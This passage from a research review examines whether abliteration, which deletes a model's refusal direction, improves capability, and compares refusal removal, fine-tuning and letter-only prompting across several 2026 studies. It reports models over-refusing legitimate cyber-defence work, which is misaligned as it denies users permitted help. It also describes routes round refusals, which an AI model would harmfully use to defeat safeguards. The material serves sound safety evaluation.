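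There are reasons to expect that abliteration, which removes a model's refusals, would restore little of the lost calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* found that instruction training does most of the damage. If so, the loss happens before or apart from learning to refuse. Part of the loss may also come from the chat format, which abliteration doesn't change. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites a 2026 study in which models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the user supplied the same answer.

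Some of the lost calibration may only be hidden, for reasons unrelated to refusal. *Just Ask for Calibration* proposes asking a model to state its confidence in words or numbers, instead of reading it from the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. This can produce better-calibrated estimates without editing or jailbreaking the model, although results vary with the model and the wording of the prompt.

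Bai and colleagues observed that preference training also makes a model's answers less varied, which could matter to someone who wants many different story ideas. They worried that this might also hurt programming, where making several different attempts raises the chance that one will work. But with any number of attempts up to 100 per problem, their largest model did better after preference training than before.

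Users who find an abliterated model more creative may be noticing more varied writing, or they may be seeing it write about subjects it used to avoid. To find out which, researchers could ask the original and edited models for many short stories on harmless subjects and measure how much each model's stories differ from one another. If the edited model's stories were no more varied than the original's, its apparent creativity would come from its greater willingness to answer.

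## When models without refusals score higher

Removing refusals can make a model much more useful, and it can sharply raise the model's score on a test where the original refused many questions. Where researchers have separated willingness to answer from capability, most of the gain has come from the model attempting tasks it used to refuse. Edited models sometimes also score higher on tasks the original never refused, but these gains are usually small, and the largest may come from how the test was run.

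### Legitimate requests that models refuse

People who defend computer networks have to ask about attacks, so they often run into over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 conversations from a competition in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. These figures include vague replies that avoided the useful details, as well as outright refusals.

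The refusal rate depended heavily on the task. The models refused 43.8% of requests for help making a system harder to break into and 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software, but none of the requests to analyse logs. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

The models refused 21.8% of students' requests that mentioned an authorised role or the competition, and 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers removed these statements from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to refuse such requests more often because attackers make the same claims. Some users could therefore get more help by leaving these statements out, without jailbreaking or editing the model.

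If a model that refused 43.8% of a defender's requests began answering all of them equally well, it would help nearly 80% more often. The defender might call it smarter, although its knowledge would be unchanged.

All three models date from 2024, so these rates may not apply to current models. Anthropic's safeguards interrupted few sessions across all uses of its much newer Fable 5, but interruptions could still be common in security work.

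### Gains only where the model had refused

In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to models that refused it to very different degrees. They asked three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder to add a well-known security flaw to safe code. Such examples help train programs that detect flaws. The researchers used 20 longer web applications and 50 short pieces of code, and ran each three times on the original models and on abliterated copies.

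| Parameters | Type of code | Requests the original refused | Original's success rate | Edited copy's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Longer | 0% | 31.7% | 25.0% |
| 3 billion | Short | 6.7% | 50.0% | 48.0% |
| 7 billion | Longer | 73.3% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| 7 billion | Short | 4.7% | 94.0% | 89.3% |
| 14 billion | Longer | 100% | 0% | 88.3% |
| 14 billion | Short | 100% | 0% | 96.7% |

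Success rose only where the original had refused most of the requests. Everywhere else it fell slightly, by amounts that could be chance.

The middle-sized model's results can help show whether the edit also improved its skill. On the longer code, the original attempted 16 of 60 requests and succeeded on 13, or 81% of its attempts. The edited copy succeeded on 54 of 60, or 90%. With only 16 attempts, the original's figure has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the difference is not evidence of added skill. Nearly all of the rise in overall success, from 21.7% to 90.0% of requests, came from the edited copy's willingness to attempt them.

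Removing refusals can't make up for a lack of ability, as the smallest model shows. The original model already attempted almost every request, but it often failed by copying the safe code and adding a comment, or by changing the wrong part. The copy with refusals removed still failed on at least half of the requests.

### More compliance, little more skill

David and Gervais (2026), in *Ablating Safety*, ran the security experiment that Young cites as evidence that compliance isn't competence. They tested three small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, on 30 authorised defensive tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code, and on ten requests that the models should refuse. The table shows averages over the three models, with the security score on a scale from 0 to 1.

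| Version | Security score | Security tasks refused | Unsafe requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.46 | 17% | 10% |
| Prompt says the work is authorised | 0.47 | 11% | 7% |
| Random direction deleted | 0.47 | 11% | 10% |
| Refusal direction deleted | 0.50 | 11% | 47% |
| Fine-tuned on security tasks | 0.87 | 0% | 13% |

After the researchers deleted the refusal direction, the models answered about 14 of the 30 unsafe requests instead of 3, but their security score rose by only 0.04. Deleting a random direction reduced refusals of the security tasks just as much as deleting the refusal direction did.

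Even the gain of 0.04 is doubtful. In a smaller pilot on the same three models, deleting the refusal direction lowered each one's security score by 0.08 to 0.12. Because the effect changes sign with the choice of questions, it isn't good evidence that the deletion released any skill.

Fine-tuning raised the score from 0.46 to 0.87, but most of that gain must have come from something other than removing refusals, most likely the 240 worked security examples used in the fine-tuning. The original model refused only 17% of the tasks. If each refusal scored zero, it averaged about 0.55 on the tasks it attempted (0.46 ÷ 0.83), so answering every task equally well would have raised its overall score only to that level.

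The models may have partly learned how to phrase answers, because fixed rules did most of the marking. David and Gervais also checked four code repairs by running them. The fine-tuned version passed two and the original passed one. Four repairs are too few to measure the gain, but the result is a reason to doubt that 0.87 means near-mastery of security work. Uncensored models made by fine-tuning may improve for the same reason.

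### Knowledge behind a refusal

A model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it correctly. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues tested this in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), using the 3,668 questions of WMDP. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B each question in two forms, once with its four answer options and once as an open question without them.

Llama refused about 10% of its attempts at the open questions and Qwen about 1%. When given answer options and told to reply with one letter, the models almost never refused, even on questions that Llama usually refused in open form. They got those questions right about as often as the rest, so they could already use the knowledge without a jailbreak or an edit.

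The instruction to give only a letter accounted for most of the drop in refusals. The researchers measured how likely Llama was to begin its reply with "I", as nearly all its refusals did, on questions it usually refused in open form but could answer correctly by letter. The probability was about 50% when the prompt included the options without this instruction and about 5% with it.

Epifantsev and colleagues then deleted Llama's refusal direction. The model became less likely to refuse the open questions, but the probability it gave to the correct letter stayed about the same. If refusal had been suppressing the model's knowledge, that probability should have gone up. This is fairly direct evidence against the unlocking view, at least for knowledge that multiple-choice questions can test.

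Picking an option is easier than writing a full answer, and a one-letter reply leaves no room for reasoning. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how good Llama's full answers would be without refusals. Both models are also small, and the researchers reported the deletion's effect on the correct letter only for Llama.

### Knowledge the model never learned

Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) presents filtering the pretraining data as a safeguard for models whose weights anyone can download and alter. If the filter works, a jailbreak has no hidden answer to reveal. An abliterated copy might still reply fluently, but its answer would be guesswork unless it could infer the answer from related facts. Someone would have to supply the missing knowledge by putting it in the prompt, giving the model a search tool or training it further.

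On open questions, a model that refuses and a model that never learned the subject can both score zero. A multiple-choice test with four options can help tell them apart. If the model that refuses picks the right answer 75% of the time and the other about 25%, the second is doing no better than chance.

The same distinction matters to developers who test for dangerous abilities, because they need to know what someone could do with a model after getting past its refusals, as well as how often it refuses now. The largest model in the code study scored zero because it refused every request, yet its edited copy succeeded on 96.7% of the short pieces of code.

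A helpful-only model, like the one Anthropic used in testing Mythos 5.1, gives a better estimate of the risk because there are no refusals to get past. The estimate can still be too low, since the fine-tuned models in the security experiment did far better than removing refusals alone could explain. Someone with access to a model's weights could both remove its refusals and train it for a particular task.

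### A 12.9-point gain in school mathematics

Some edited models reportedly score higher than their originals on ordinary tests. These gains are harder to explain by a greater willingness to answer, because the originals rarely refuse those questions. The most striking gain is 12.9 points on GSM8K, which whw2026 reports in *The benchmark of this version* for an abliterated copy of Gemma 4 26B. The original and the copy answered different numbers of questions. The table shows how many each got right and the standard error of the difference, calculated as if the two sets of questions were separate samples.

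| Benchmark | Original | Edited copy | Difference (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75 of 90 | 126 of 131 | +12.9 | 4.3 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 66 of 90 | 159 of 200 | +6.2 | 5.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 62 of 90 | 148 of 200 | +5.1 | 5.8 |
| IFEval | 47 of 54 | 49 of 54 | +3.7 | 6.0 |
| C-Eval (Chinese-language exams) | 69 of 90 | 79 of 105 | −1.4 | 6.1 |
| HumanEval | 89 of 90 | 155 of 164 | −4.4 | 2.1 |
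| GPQA Diamond | 64 of 90 | 125 of 198 | −8.0 | 5.9 |

Five of the seven differences, including the loss on GPQA Diamond, are well within the range of chance. The gain on GSM8K is three times its standard error, so it probably isn't due to chance.

The original model's score of 83.3% seems low, because Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 E4B* reports 87.0% on the same benchmark for a much smaller Gemma 4 model. Something about whw2026's test, such as the unsuitable prompts, may have lowered the original's score.

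Unfinished replies may explain the original model's lower GSM8K score. whw2026 reported that the original took about 30 seconds per GSM8K problem and the edited copy about 20, while both took about 56 seconds per GPQA Diamond question. If the original sometimes kept reasoning until it hit a limit, it would have been slower and less accurate on GSM8K. The timings alone can't prove this, and whw2026's post doesn't include the replies.

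The same Gemma model can lose points this way without any change to its refusals. *Gemma-4-26B-A4B FP8* compares two versions that store the model's weights at different numerical precision. Both scored 81.5% overall, but the compressed version scored 6.7 points lower on GSM8K because some of its reasoning never finished. The test had only about 30 problems per benchmark, so that gap amounts to two problems.

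The HumanEval result may also have a technical cause. The edited copy failed nine programming problems, and whw2026's table lists nine errors for it. The original failed one problem and has one error. Some of the failures may therefore have come from how the programs were run, and whw2026 had already warned that the HumanEval scores weren't very reliable.

Larger tests of other models edited by the same developer found no comparable gain. On the full set of 1,319 GSM8K problems, the developer's edited copy of Gemma 4 12B scored 0.9 points below the original, according to Abliterlitics. The edited copy of the smaller E4B model scored less than 0.2 points above its original.

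Publishing all seven results, as whw2026 did, guards against selective reporting. Suppose an edit has no effect, and many people each run seven independent benchmarks on it. Each benchmark has about a 2.5% chance of showing a gain of more than two standard errors, so about 16% of the testers would see at least one such gain (1 − 0.975⁷). If those testers posted only their best result and the others posted nothing, readers would see a series of apparent improvements.

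### Better at mathematics, worse at science

The most consistent gains come from the E4B model. Abliterlitics tested 23 altered copies of it on GSM8K and concluded that abliteration can improve mathematics. Sixteen beat the original, by up to 2 points. Two of those still refused about as often as the original, so losing refusal can't explain their tiny gains. The other 14 complied with at least 72.5% of harmful requests, compared with 30.8% for the original, and gained about 1 point on average.

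All 14 copies made a small gain in mathematics, which is consistent enough to take seriously, but they also all scored lower than the original on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, by an average of 2.4 points. Someone who reported only one of these tests could conclude that removing refusal had made every copy smarter or worse, depending on the test.

Both patterns are weaker evidence than 14 separate experiments would be, because every copy is compared with the same original score and some copies are nearly the same model. Two copies have identical weights, yet their scores differed by about half a point on GSM8K and 1 point on GPQA Diamond.

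The mathematics gains also didn't grow as refusals fell. The copy that complied with all 400 harmful requests gained less than 0.2 points, while one that complied with 76.3% gained 1.5. Abliterlitics attributes the gains to shorter reasoning. The published reply lengths don't clearly support this, because half of the 14 copies, including the highest-scoring one, wrote longer replies on average than the original model. If those lengths cover only the final answers, though, the reasoning could still have become shorter.

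Part of the gain came from the scoring method. Abliterlitics scored each reply in two ways. The strict method accepts an answer only if it follows a particular marker, while the flexible method takes the last number in the reply. Flexible scoring reduces the average gain of the 14 copies from about 1 point to 0.8. One copy that had also been fine-tuned for role-play scored 60.4% under the strict method and 81.0% under the flexible one. A tester who used different methods for the original and the edited copy could create a large gain or loss by accident.

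Even a badly damaged model can do better on one test. The most downloaded of the 23 copies, with almost 800,000 downloads, lost 20.9 points on GSM8K and 14.4 on IFEval but gained 4 points on GPQA Diamond, or eight of the 198 questions. Its popularity doesn't reflect its overall performance, and its maker could have advertised an improvement in graduate-level science.

### A developer's claim of better reasoning

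Jim Lai claims in *Norm-Preserving Biprojected Abliteration* that the edit improved reasoning, but his claim rests on one model's leaderboard score, with no margin of error. The gain hasn't appeared in other models. Young's version of the edit slightly lowered the average score across ten models. Abliterlitics tested a copy of Gemma 4 12B made with a similar norm-preserving edit, and it scored 0.6 points below the original on GSM8K and 2.0 below on MMLU-Pro. On the GSM8K problems that each version finished, the copy scored 0.4 points higher, a difference small enough to be noise.
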